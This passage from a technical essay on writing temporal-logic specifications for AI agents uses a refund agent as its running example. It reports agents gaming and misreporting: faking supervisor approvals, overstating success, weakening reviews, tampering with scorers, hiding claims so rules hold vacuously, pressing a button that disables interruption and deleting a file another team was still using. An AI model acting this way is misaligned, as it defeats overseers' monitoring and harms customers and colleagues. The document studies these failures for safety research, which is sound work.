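| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |

The two commercial models date from the second half of 2025. Agent-C helped the weaker Qwen3-32B most, doubling its completion rate in both domains. Agent-C made a bigger difference when customers wanted something the policy forbids. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in four without Agent-C and in all 17 with it.

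The theorem predicts the columns of 100%, but an agent can also score 100% by doing nothing after the monitor blocks its violations. Even with Agent-C, between 20% and 64% of the tasks in the table were not completed.

The theorem covers only the rules that somebody encoded, and only runs that end with a marker meaning that the trace may safely stop there. If the agent tries to finish before sending the customer a required confirmation, Agent-C ends the run with an error marker instead, and the theorem doesn't cover such runs. So Agent-C can't make an agent confirm a refund either.

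Another condition is that no other process changes the tools' data during the run. In a real shop, a colleague might edit an order between the check and the refund, and the refund would then go through based on outdated information.

Premise 1 matters too. Some of the airline and retail rules require the customer's explicit consent. To represent consent in the trace, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called *action_confirmed*, which only records that the customer has agreed. The solver can check that the agent called this tool before changing an order, but not that the customer said yes. An agent that misreads the conversation, or that has learned that calling the tool prevents refusals, can satisfy the rule without asking the customer.

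All of these monitors can check only the calls that pass through them. Xiao and colleagues say that ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately. If the refund agent can also run its own scripts, and a script can reach the payment system, the trace may satisfy the approval rule even though the agent has issued unapproved refunds.

Incomplete records also cause false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from a prompt-injection benchmark and checked them against general-purpose temporal rules. The rules raised an alarm in 70% of the runs with a successful attack, but also in 29% of the harmless ones. The logs contain no approvals, so a rule that forbids refunds before approval would flag every refund.

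## Goals that no formula about single runs can express

Premise 5 requires the formula to match what its author wants. It can fail because the author picked the wrong formula or because no available formula is right. Some goals that LTLf can't express need only a slightly richer logic. Others depend on how likely a run is, how bad it is, or what the agent would have done in a different run, and no logic whose formulas are simply true or false of single runs can express them.

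### Counting in cycles

De Giacomo and Vardi bring together older results that determine exactly what LTLf can express. One is that LTLf is equivalent to first-order logic over finite traces. In that logic, variables stand for steps, and a formula can refer to which propositions are true at a step and which of two steps comes first. The confirmation rule becomes

∀x (refund(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ confirm(y)))

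LTLf can define exactly the same sets of sequences as star-free regular expressions. Ordinary regular expressions describe sets of sequences using choice, concatenation and the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. Star-free expressions replace the star with complement, which gives every sequence that a pattern does not match.

LTLf has no star, so it can't count in cycles. Suppose the shop wants a log entry at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, with entries optional at odd steps. A DFA with three states can check this, but no LTLf formula can express it. The obvious formula, log ∧ G(log → ¬XX¬log), is too strict. It requires an entry at step 0 and another entry two steps after each one, unless the run ends first, so an agent that makes an optional entry at step 1 must then make one at step 3.

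Every other attempt fails too, because for each LTLf formula there is some number n such that extending a block of n identical steps to n + 1 doesn't change whether the formula is true. If a trace has log entries at the first n steps and a gap at the next one, adding one more entry before the gap moves the gap from an odd step to an even one, or the reverse. This changes whether the trace is acceptable, but not whether the formula is true. The same argument shows that no LTLf formula can express a rule that a shop might want, that a supervisor reviews every second refund.

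De Giacomo and Vardi's remedy is LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. If ρ is a regular expression, ⟨ρ⟩φ is true when some stretch of steps that matches ρ leads to a step where φ is true. [ρ]φ is true when every such stretch leads to a step where φ is true. The logging rule is then

[(true; true)*] log

Since *true* matches any single step, (true; true)* matches any stretch with an even number of steps, including zero, and *log* has to be true at the end of each.

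LDLf can express everything that a DFA can check. Testing whether some trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, so the extra expressiveness doesn't make the test harder in the worst case. Regular expressions alone would be just as expressive, but they have no "and" or "not". Adding these makes the test so hard that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time.

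A developer who controls the labelling function often doesn't need LDLf. If the function supplies a proposition *even*, the LTLf formula G(even → log) is enough. Neither LTLf nor LDLf can require at least as many confirmations as refunds when the number of unconfirmed refunds has no limit, because a finite automaton can't keep an unbounded count.

### What the agent could or would have done

When a developer proves that a strategy satisfies a formula on every run, the formula applies to each run separately. But some goals concern the set of runs as a whole.

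One such goal is that the supervisor *can* always stop the agent. If nobody presses the stop button during a run, the log is the same whether or not the button works. De Giacomo and Vardi note that formulas about single runs can't express that an action is possible, because they concern only what actually happens. The nearest single-run formula, G(press → F stopped), is true on every run of an agent that locks the supervisor out of the control room. Branching-time logics like CTL can state the goal as AG EF stopped, which means that at every point of every run, some continuation leads to a stop. Another goal that single-run formulas can't express is non-conflictingness, the condition that a robot leave its environment's assumptions achievable.

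Another is that the agent's behaviour not depend on something it should ignore. Suppose the shop lets its agent grant goodwill refunds as it sees fit, but not on the basis of nationality. Consider four policies:

| Policy | Foreign customer | Domestic customer |
|---|---|---|
| generous | refund | refund |
| strict | no refund | no refund |
| biased | no refund | refund |
| reverse-biased | refund | no refund |

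The generous and strict policies are both acceptable, so a suitable formula would have to be true on all their runs. Together, those runs include all four combinations of customer and decision, so the formula would also be true on every run of the biased policy.

Replacing the formula with a numerical score for each run doesn't help. The average scores of the two biased policies add up to the same total as those of the generous and strict policies, whatever the scores and the share of foreign customers, so the two biased policies can't both score below the other two.

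Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. The logic HyperLTL can state them by first quantifying over runs: for all runs π and π′ with the same inputs apart from nationality, G(refund in π ↔ refund in π′). A monitor that watches one run can never detect a violation, but a tester can by giving the agent the same case twice with only the passport changed. If the agent acts at random, the tester has to repeat the case many times with each passport and compare how often the agent grants refunds.

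### How bad and how likely

An unapproved refund of €5 violates the approval rule just as much as one of €5,000. After the first unapproved refund, the run violates the formula no matter how many more follow. A developer can write separate formulas for small and large refunds and weight them, as some synthesis methods for ranked goals allow, but the weights are not part of the logic.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, compared forbidding a violation with pricing it. A simulated robot arm had to push a cube to the opposite side of a 3-by-3 grid, and the centre cell was off limits. One planner ignored this rule. Another charged each predicted violation as if it left the cube 6.7 cm further from its goal, and a third discarded every push that it predicted would break the rule. Each made 400 attempts:

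| Treatment of violations | Cube reached the goal cell | Cube stayed entirely out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| priced | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| forbidden | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The planner that forbade violations still committed many because it often mispredicted where the cube would stop. It also reached the goal less often, partly because another rule froze it after a violation. Penalizing violations instead gave a compromise that no formula could have specified, but somebody had to set the penalty for a violation at 6.7 cm.

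A formula about single runs also can't express probabilities. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds, where each move has a 30% chance of going wrong. The drone should have at least a 75% chance of avoiding a playground. A single run either crosses the playground or doesn't, so it can't have this property. PCTL, a logic with probability bounds, can state this property for a policy as P≥0.75[¬F playground].

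This goal also differs from making G ¬playground as likely as possible. In the simulation, the fastest policy had an expected reward of 142 but almost always crossed the playground. A method that pushed the probability of avoiding it close to 100% ended with a reward just below 110. Another method, which went back to improving the reward whenever the probability was above 75%, reached almost 120 because the threshold left the drone some freedom to fly faster.

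### Comparing seventeen ways to state an objective

Although these examples favor rewards, neither rewards nor formulas can replace the other. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) show this in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 formalisms, including LTL, reward machines and Markov rewards (discounted rewards that depend only on the latest transition).

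The comparison is based on how objectives rank policies. In a given environment, an objective ranks all policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. An LTL formula ranks policies by how likely they are to satisfy it. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The comparison uses whole rankings rather than only the best policies because training often fails to find the best policy, and the objective then has to rank imperfect ones correctly.

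Markov rewards can express a strict ranking of three outcomes, but LTL can't. Suppose the agent can answer a customer today, tomorrow or next week, and each choice has a certain outcome. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 rank these from best to worst. A formula is either true or false of each outcome, so at least two of them tie.

Conversely, a formula can rank policies in a way that discounted Markov rewards can't. Suppose an agent runs forever, and its policy is to delete the customer database with probability α at each step and otherwise wait. If α is 0, G ¬deleted holds with probability 1. If α is positive, the deletion eventually happens with probability 1, so the formula ranks all policies with positive α equally, below the one that never deletes. With discounted rewards, a policy's value approaches that of never deleting as α shrinks, because a deletion that probably won't happen for a million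 steps hardly affects the return. So if all the deleting policies have the same value, never deleting must have that value too.

Subramani and colleagues consider only infinite runs, and this example depends on them. In a run of 100 steps, a policy with an α of one in a million has a 99.99% chance of keeping the database. The formula's ranking then changes gradually with α, and a simple penalty for deletion reproduces it. The ranking of three outcomes works just as well on finite runs.

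Another of their examples does too. Adapted to an AI agent, it has the agent send a customer a username and then a password, each by email or text message. For security, the two should go by different channels. The LTLf formula is (email ∧ X ¬email) ∨ (¬email ∧ X email). With Markov rewards, sending the password by text must get a higher reward than sending it by email if the username went by email, and a lower one if the username went by text. But a Markov reward for sending the password can't depend on how the username was sent, so it can't meet both conditions. A reward machine can, because its state records the first channel.

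Subramani and colleagues also consider only stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. They report that every result showing one formalism can't express another still holds for policies with memory, but some of the positive results don't. What a reward can express depends on what the state records. In the combined process used for training, the states include the DFA's, so Markov rewards can depend on the past and the password problem disappears.

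The comparison also covers scoring each run by any function and ranking policies by their average score. Even this can't express a threshold like the drone's 75%, because raising the probability of a good run from 75% to 90% always raises the average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if only finitely many runs are possible, an average score can represent any ranking of policies by the probabilities of their runs, provided the ranking meets certain conditions. One condition is independence, which requires that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C. Goals that no average score can express must therefore violate independence or a continuity condition.

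Subramani and colleagues ask whether this makes such goals unreasonable. The objection is fair for thresholds. Hardly anyone is indifferent between a 76% and a 99% chance of avoiding a playground, and the threshold is probably a convenient substitute for a trade-off that nobody wanted to quantify. The objection is much weaker for the rule about nationality, which violates independence because it concerns how the agent decides and not just which outcomes occur.

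### What to do after a violation

Once the refund agent has issued an unapproved refund, every continuation of the run violates the approval rule equally, including one where the agent hides what it did. The shop would presumably want the agent to report the refund to its supervisor. Philosophers call such a duty to report a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that arises because somebody has violated another duty.

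Such duties are common in law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds several in the EU's AI Act. For example, the bodies that assess high-risk AI systems must meet certain requirements, and if one stops meeting them, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its appointment.

The refund agent's goal must again rank three outcomes: waiting for approval is best, an unapproved refund with a report is worse, and one without a report is worst. A formula that requires both approval and a report of any violation is false in both bad cases, so it can't rank them. A formula that requires either approval or a report is true whether the agent waits or reports a violation, so an agent that can easily report has no reason to wait. The developer can instead keep the two requirements separate and count how many hold. The count is two if the agent waits, one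 if it reports an unapproved refund, and zero if it makes one without reporting it.

This works for two rules. Legal rules also have exceptions and permissions, and translating them one at a time can produce errors. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, starts with the natural translation of "A is forbidden" as G ¬A. A violation is then G ¬A ∧ A, which is always false, so a duty triggered by the violation never arises. Governatori therefore adds a compensation operator, ⊗. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later.

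Even so, permissions cause trouble. Governatori's example is a fictional privacy act with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected information before looking at it makes up for the violation.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. About a dozen legal professionals agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal, but Governatori's translation accepts the company's conduct. The translation represents "A is permitted" as F A, so the company's collection of personal information counts as permission to collect it.

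As Governatori concedes, this shows that one translation fails, not that LTL can't describe the lawful runs. Adding a formula that forbids collecting medical information without a court order would fix the example. But someone has to derive that prohibition from the law by hand, and do it again whenever the law changes.

Deontic logics have separate operators for what is obligatory and what is permitted, so they can describe an agent violating a duty without contradiction. In the logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use, an agent ought to ensure something if every strategy that maximises its expected reward ensures it. They tested a contrary-to-duty obligation on the drone. Its first duty is to move to a checkpoint, with at least a 70% chance of success. If the wind blows it towards the playground instead, it ought to return to its starting point, with at least a 60% chance of success, and try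 again. They forced the drone off course in the model and verified the second duty from there.

The check is useful because it shows in advance how the agent will act after something has gone wrong. But the duties come from the reward, so if hiding an unapproved refund increased the reward, then under this logic the agent ought to hide it.

Waldner, Governatori and colleagues write the duties down separately from the reward, in defeasible deontic logic, where some rules override others. Under one of their rules, the cube must stay out of the centre, and if it is there, it must leave. When this fallback applies, the planner makes the nearest legal cell its new goal.

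In one experiment, the rules changed at the third step of each run. Any permission to cross the centre ended, and the cube had to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there with permission. By the next step, it had left the centre in 114 of the 152 runs. This shows that an agent can recover from a violation it didn't choose, but it doesn't show how much the fallback contributed, because the order to return to the starting cell would also have moved the cube out of the centre.

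Duties of this kind depend heavily on premise 1, that the propositions report the world correctly. For the planner that forbade violations, the fallback applied 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre. The robot had misjudged its position and was making up for a violation that had never happened. If a refund agent makes such a mistake, a fallback of reporting to its supervisor wastes a few minutes, but a fallback of reversing the payment takes away money the customer was owed.

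## Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

Suppose every run of the refund agent last week satisfied its formula. The log may still contain approvals that the supervisor never gave, in which case premise 1, that the propositions report the world correctly, would fail. Or the agent may have discouraged customers so strongly that nobody asked for a refund, or emailed customers' bank details to a courier, which no rule forbids. In either of those cases premise 5 would fail, because the shop wanted something that its formula doesn't require.

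### A trigger that never occurs

Take the rule that every customer who claims a refund they are due eventually gets it:

G(claim → F refund)

An agent that runs the chat can hide the claim form or falsely tell customers that the return period is over. *Claim* then never becomes true, so the rule is vacuously satisfied on every run. The robot in the maze did something similar when it trapped the obstacle, but it made an assumption about its environment false rather than preventing the trigger of its own goal.

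Verifiers detect vacuity by changing a part of the formula and checking again. Under a definition that Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, take as their starting point, a subformula ψ does not affect the satisfaction of φ in a system if the system also satisfies

∀x φ[ψ ← x].

A subformula ψ of φ makes no difference in a system if φ still holds there when ψ is replaced by a new proposition x, whatever values x takes at each step. A system satisfies φ vacuously if φ holds in it and at least one subformula of φ makes no difference in this sense.

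If ψ occurs only once, the verifier only has to replace ψ with the least favourable constant, which is *false* if ψ is under an even number of negations and *true* if the number is odd. In the rule about claims, *refund* is under no negation. Replacing it with *false* gives G(claim → F false), which is the same as G ¬claim. So the verifier checks whether the agent also satisfies G ¬claim. If it does, the rule holds vacuously.

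This check detects only triggers that never occur. An agent that prevents 999 out of 1,000 claims and pays the remaining one passes, because a single run with a claim violates G ¬claim.

For a single finite trace, the corresponding test requires the trace to satisfy φ and to violate every strengthened version of it. For the rule about claims, this means satisfying G(claim → F refund) ∧ F claim. Maggi, Montali and colleagues (2016), in *Semantical Vacuity Detection in Declarative Process Mining*, show that the result can depend on how somebody wrote the formula. Here are two ways to require a confirmation after each refund and before the next one, assuming that only one event happens per step:

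- G(refund → X(¬refund U confirm))
- G(refund → F confirm) ∧ G(refund → X((¬refund U confirm) ∨ G ¬confirm))

The two formulas are equivalent, but in the longer one, G ¬confirm can never make the formula true, because the first half already requires a confirmation. Replacing G ¬confirm with *false* therefore changes nothing, and every satisfying trace counts as vacuous under the test. With the shorter formula, a trace consisting of a refund, an idle step and a confirmation passes the test. Maggi and colleagues avoid the problem by working from the formula's automaton and the four verdicts that monitors use, which are the same for equivalent formulas.

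Some formulas contain a part that makes no difference, whatever the system does. Fisman and colleagues call these formulas inherently vacuous. Suppose a shop writes G(vip → F confirm) ∧ G(¬vip → F confirm). The proposition *vip* has no effect, since the formula is equivalent to G F confirm, which on finite traces requires only a confirmation at the last step. The shop presumably meant to treat important customers differently, so the redundancy suggests a mistake. A program can check for such redundancy before any agent exists. The check needs only memory polynomial in the formula's length when the formula describes a complete system, but it takes up to doubly exponential time, like synthesis itself, when the formula is input for synthesis.

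Vacuity is common in practice. Engineers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in the 1990s that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Published benchmark specifications in GR(1), the restricted class of LTL that slugs accepts, also often contain inherently vacuous parts. Removing these parts can make synthesis considerably faster.

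### Vacuity in trained policies

A learned policy may trigger a rule in some runs and not in others, so a yes-or-no test loses information. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, defines a score for policies trained on LTLf formulas. Let φ⁻ be the strengthened formula. The vacuity of policy π is

V(π) = P(run satisfies φ⁻ | run satisfies φ).

For the confirmation rule, φ⁻ is G ¬refund. An agent that issues refunds in 10% of the runs that satisfy φ therefore scores 0.9. If no run satisfies φ, the score is undefined.

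An honest agent can have a high score. If each run serves one customer and one customer in ten is due a refund, an honest agent scores about 0.9. Bacchiani therefore compares the score with two baselines. The first is the lowest score any policy can reach while satisfying φ with at least a given probability. The refund agent could reach 0 by refunding everybody, so this baseline alone would make an honest agent look evasive. The second is the average score of trained policies whose probability of satisfying φ is within 0.02 of the agent's and whose task return differs from the agent's by at most 5% of the range of possible returns.

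The main experiment uses FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds an optional activation square and a reset square, and the formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two routes of eight moves reach the goal safely. One passes the activation square and later the reset square, and the other avoids the activation square, which makes the last clause vacuous. The formula and the task reward rank them equally. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards:

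| Reward | Vacuity compared with similar policies (95% interval) | Policies that avoided the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| for the task only | −0.073 (−0.190 to +0.033) | about 57% |
| for satisfying the formula | +0.237 (+0.145 to +0.325) | 88% |
| for satisfying the formula, with bonuses for progress | −0.165 (−0.270 to −0.060) | about 48% |

The last column can be derived from the others. The map is deterministic, so each policy has a single run and scores either 0 or 1. Of the 50 policies rewarded for satisfying the formula, 44 scored above their comparison group, so those 44 must have scored 1.

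Rewarding satisfaction made the reset clause less likely to matter, possibly because entering the activation square creates an obligation that an exploring agent often fails to meet. The progress bonuses don't change which policies are optimal, so the difference between 88% and 48% comes entirely from which optimal policy the learner found.

It is easy to read too much into a low score, because a clause can be active on a run without having influenced the agent. The policies in the first row never received any reward for the formula, yet about 43% of them exercised the reset clause simply because their route passed both squares.

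Bacchiani proves that one often can't test a clause's influence by weakening it, retraining and comparing the policies. If some policy satisfies the full formula with probability 1, it also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1. That policy is then optimal for both formulas, so any difference between the trained policies may be an accident of learning. Many weakenings are unusable for simpler reasons. Bacchiani found 4,526 places where 173 published task specifications could be weakened, but only 631 passed basic checks, such as whether the result was trivially true or equivalent to another weakening. Comparing conflicting goals does work. When one formula required visiting the activation square and another forbade it, all 50 policies trained on each formula complied with it, as expected.

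The other environments gave a mixture of results:

| Environment | Clause under examination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | after a maintenance warning, visit the maintenance point | no policy ever triggered the warning |
| OfficeWorld, hazards | never touch the decorations | every policy took a free route around them |
| OfficeWorld, order | coffee then mail, or mail then coffee | every policy succeeded, and each order went unused in about half of them |
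| Water tank | after a switch, stay in the new mode for a while | policies trained on the formula nearly always satisfied it, and always exercised the clause |
| 9×9 grid with bombs | after three bomb contacts in a row, avoid the next | satisfying policies: 28 of 28 with progress bonuses, 0 of 28 with either other reward |
| 15×9 grid with an enemy | after the enemy comes close, get away from it | the same pattern, 11 of 11 and 0 of 11 |
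| Absent supervisor | no punishable act while the supervisor is away | formula satisfied in all runs with progress bonuses, in half with either other reward |
| Safe interruptibility | never press the button that disables interruption | 47 of 50 policies pressed it when trained on the task alone, none when trained on the formula |
| Whisky and gold | avoid the whisky | 27 of 50 policies avoided it when trained on the task alone, all when trained on the formula |

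Vacuity isn't the main problem in most of these cases. On the two larger grids, learners without progress bonuses never found a policy that satisfied the formula, even after a million or more training episodes. In the OfficeWorld ordering task, one half of an "or" goes unused, which is harmless. Bacchiani treats the idle clause in the taxi task as a feature of the environment, but the only evidence is that all five policies for each reward avoided the warning.

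Bacchiani's environments are all small enough to solve exactly, and only FrozenLake showed that the reward affects vacuity among equally good policies. That result held with a second learning algorithm and with rewards a tenth or ten times as large. It shows that a policy can satisfy a formula without testing one of its clauses, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

Bacchiani recommends testing such policies in scenarios that force the trigger. This is good advice for the refund agent, since the shop needs to know what the agent does when a claim arrives. The further advice to prefer a policy that exercises the clause doesn't always hold. If a rule requires the agent to report every unapproved refund, the best agent satisfies it vacuously, by never issuing one.

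### Labels that are wrong

A formula has no access to the world except through its labels. Suppose the labelling function sets *approve* to true whenever the agent reports that its supervisor has approved a refund. The agent reports an approval that nobody gave, and the trace is the familiar one:

{approve}, {refund}, {confirm}

Both of the agent's rules are true of this trace, and a proof that the strategy satisfies them is still correct.

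AI agents sometimes make such claims. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success, and 1.9% contained severe cases of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission. Some of these agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Another deleted a test it couldn't convert and then declared the tests converted. In sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%, so they vary a lot with the setting. A labelling function that relies on the agent's own account would still get some labels wrong in either setting.

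Honest mistakes are easier to allow for. Suppose the recorded trace satisfies the formula with probability p, and the probability that label errors hide a violation is at most η. Every run with a satisfying record either really satisfies the formula or has a hidden violation, so the true probability of satisfaction is at least

p − η.

If a run has n steps and m propositions, and each label is wrong with probability at most ε, then the probability η that at least one label is wrong is at most n·m·ε. This bound holds even if the errors aren't independent. With 50 steps, three propositions and an error rate of 0.1%, it is 15%. A proof that the recorded trace always satisfies the formula then guarantees only that the real run satisfies it with probability at least 85%.

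The bound is often too pessimistic, because many errors can't hide a violation. For the approval rule, the dangerous errors are an approval recorded too early and a refund that goes unrecorded. A missed approval only causes a false alarm. But a single false approval lets every later refund in the run pass, because the rule's DFA never leaves *approved*. If a classifier reading the supervisor's messages wrongly detects an approval at 0.1% of steps, and the supervisor takes 100 steps to reply, the chance of at least one false approval in that time is about 9.5%.

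A softened automaton like DeepDFA could track some of this uncertainty. If the classifier gives an approval a probability of 0.9, the automaton assigns 0.9 to *approved*, and a monitor could hold back refunds until that number reaches 0.999. But three messages at 0.9 each would reach it, because the automaton treats their errors as independent. If all three repeat the same ambiguous phrase, the classifier may make the same mistake three times.

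All of this assumes that we know the classifier's error rate for the agent that will run. A rate measured on ordinary conversations may not apply to an agent that benefits from errors. For example, a learner might have the goal of eventually issuing a refund, but never before approval. If it waits for real approvals, it succeeds in 80% of runs. It then finds that the classifier always mistakes one of its own messages for an approval, so it sends that message and issues the refund without waiting. The recorded success rate rises to 100% while the true rate falls to zero, and training rewards the change. The classifier may still be 99.9% accurate on everyone else's messages.

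The best protection is probably to take the label from a record the agent can't write to, such as an entry the approval system creates when the supervisor logs in and presses a button. This removes the agent's easiest way to fake an approval, but the agent can still use a misleading message to persuade the supervisor to press the button.

### What the formula doesn't mention

Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, call specifications like these "open" because they allow every run that violates none of their rules. A flowchart is "closed" because it allows only the runs that somebody drew. Open specifications suit varied work like customer service, where nobody could draw every good conversation in advance, but they also allow any side effect that their rules don't mention.

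Suppose a formula requires the refund agent to obtain an approval, issue the refund and confirm it, but the agent's supervisor is slow to answer. The agent could send the supervisor 200 messages in an hour, or say that the customer is about to sue, without violating the formula. If such messages make approval more likely, an agent trained to satisfy the formula has a reason to send them.

Current agents exploit gaps in their tasks at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating here includes tampering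 with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion would have satisfied the agent's goal if it had been written as F space_freed.

The instructions also affect whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round.

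The developer of the cache agent can add a clause such as G ¬(delete ∧ in_use). This rules out deleting files that are in use, provided that the label *in_use* is correct. The agent could still free space by moving the files to a disk where another team's work then fails. A new clause also brings back the earlier problems, because its labels can be wrong and it may have a trigger that the agent can avoid.

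*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) provides a rough analogy in its experiment with prohibitions in prompts. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when the prompt had no instruction against cheating, and in 8.5% when it listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. However, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. A monitor would have blocked the listed behaviours, which the prompt only discouraged, but it would have had no effect on cheating that nobody had listed.

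Verifiers can look for gaps in a formula before an agent finds them by changing the *system* instead of the formula, a method Fisman and colleagues mention as a relative of vacuity checking. If somebody alters the refund agent to insult every customer and it still satisfies its formula, the formula doesn't cover politeness. This method can reveal many gaps, but only those exposed by the alterations somebody tries. The formula shouldn't cover everything, though, because a shop that fixed every word of every conversation wouldn't need an agent.

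A developer can deal with some unforeseen cases by listing the allowed tools in the specification. If each tool has its own proposition and every step is a tool call, the formula G(lookup ∨ ask ∨ refund ∨ confirm) forbids every tool that isn't on the list, including tools the shop installs next year. The agent then can't use a new tool even when it would help. The list also restricts only which tools the agent uses, so it still allows the 200 messages to the supervisor, which are all calls to *ask*.

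### Harms that the formula does name

A partial specification is still useful, because adding a clause can only rule out runs. If a monitor enforces the approval rule with accurate labels, the agent can't issue an unapproved refund, whatever else the specification leaves out. Many of the worst outcomes, such as overdrafts, are easy to name, so a shop can forbid them without fully defining good service.

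Bacchiani's interruption experiment supports this reply, since naming one harm in the formula was enough to remove it.

Even the best policy satisfies F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed in only half of all runs, because interruption keeps the agent from its goal in the other half. If the agent had another way to prevent interruption that the formula didn't mention, it could double its success rate by using it. The developer could change the first part to F(goal ∨ interrupted), so that interruption no longer counts as failure, but then an agent that finds the goal difficult has a reason to get itself interrupted.

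## Whether people can write and check the formulas

The gaps in the refund agent's specification would matter less if somebody at the shop could find them by reading the formulas. People often cite this readability as a reason to prefer formal goals. A formula is short and has an exact meaning, so a person can inspect it, whereas nobody can read a goal off the weights of a neural network.

For a long time, hardly anybody tested whether people can write and check temporal-logic formulas. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or something similar. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors interpret the specifications it produced.

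### Checking somebody else's formula

Siu and colleagues then ran such an experiment with 62 adults. Each participant saw the starting positions for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL whose formulas can put numerical limits on quantities and time. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. A reviewer at the shop has a similar job, because they have to check that every run the formula allows is acceptable, not just some of them.

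Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33% on average. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50%.

Participants also tended to err in the dangerous direction, since they were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who reviewed the refund agent's rules this way would see that they allow an approval followed by a refund and a confirmation, but would not notice that they also allow ten more refunds on the same approval.

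Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence was little help in finding the errors. The 13 who knew formal methods were very confident either way, although familiarity went with somewhat higher scores. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols were not the whole problem.

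The 45% doesn't measure how often a trained reviewer would misjudge an LTLf formula, because the logic was different, most participants had no training in it, and the task combined reading a formula with working out a game. Participants also had little to lose from a wrong answer beyond a 67-cent bonus. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is more encouraging. Its participants could mostly understand a logic for asking how a driving agent behaves, though some ignored the constraints on the agent's trace.

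### Writing a formula

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested LTLf itself. They collected more than 3,000 responses in five surveys, mostly about simple systems such as a panel with three coloured lights. Two of the surveys went to students on a course about LTLf synthesis and planning, and one to a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI. The other two tested beginners on ordinary LTL, before and after a lecture on it. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

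| Group | Does this trace satisfy the formula? | Describe the formula in English | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| LTLf students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| LTL beginners, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| LTL beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The surveys asked different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but every group found questions about single traces easiest and writing formulas hardest. An earlier study of LTL by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) also found writing harder than reading. Researchers who already knew some LTL got 28% of their formulas wrong, and students got 47% wrong. That project began after two of its authors heard a robotics talk that made a mistake when introducing LTL, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

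One typical error came from a prompt asking for the red light to be on exactly once. For a shop that wants exactly one refund per run, the wrong answer would be

F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund)

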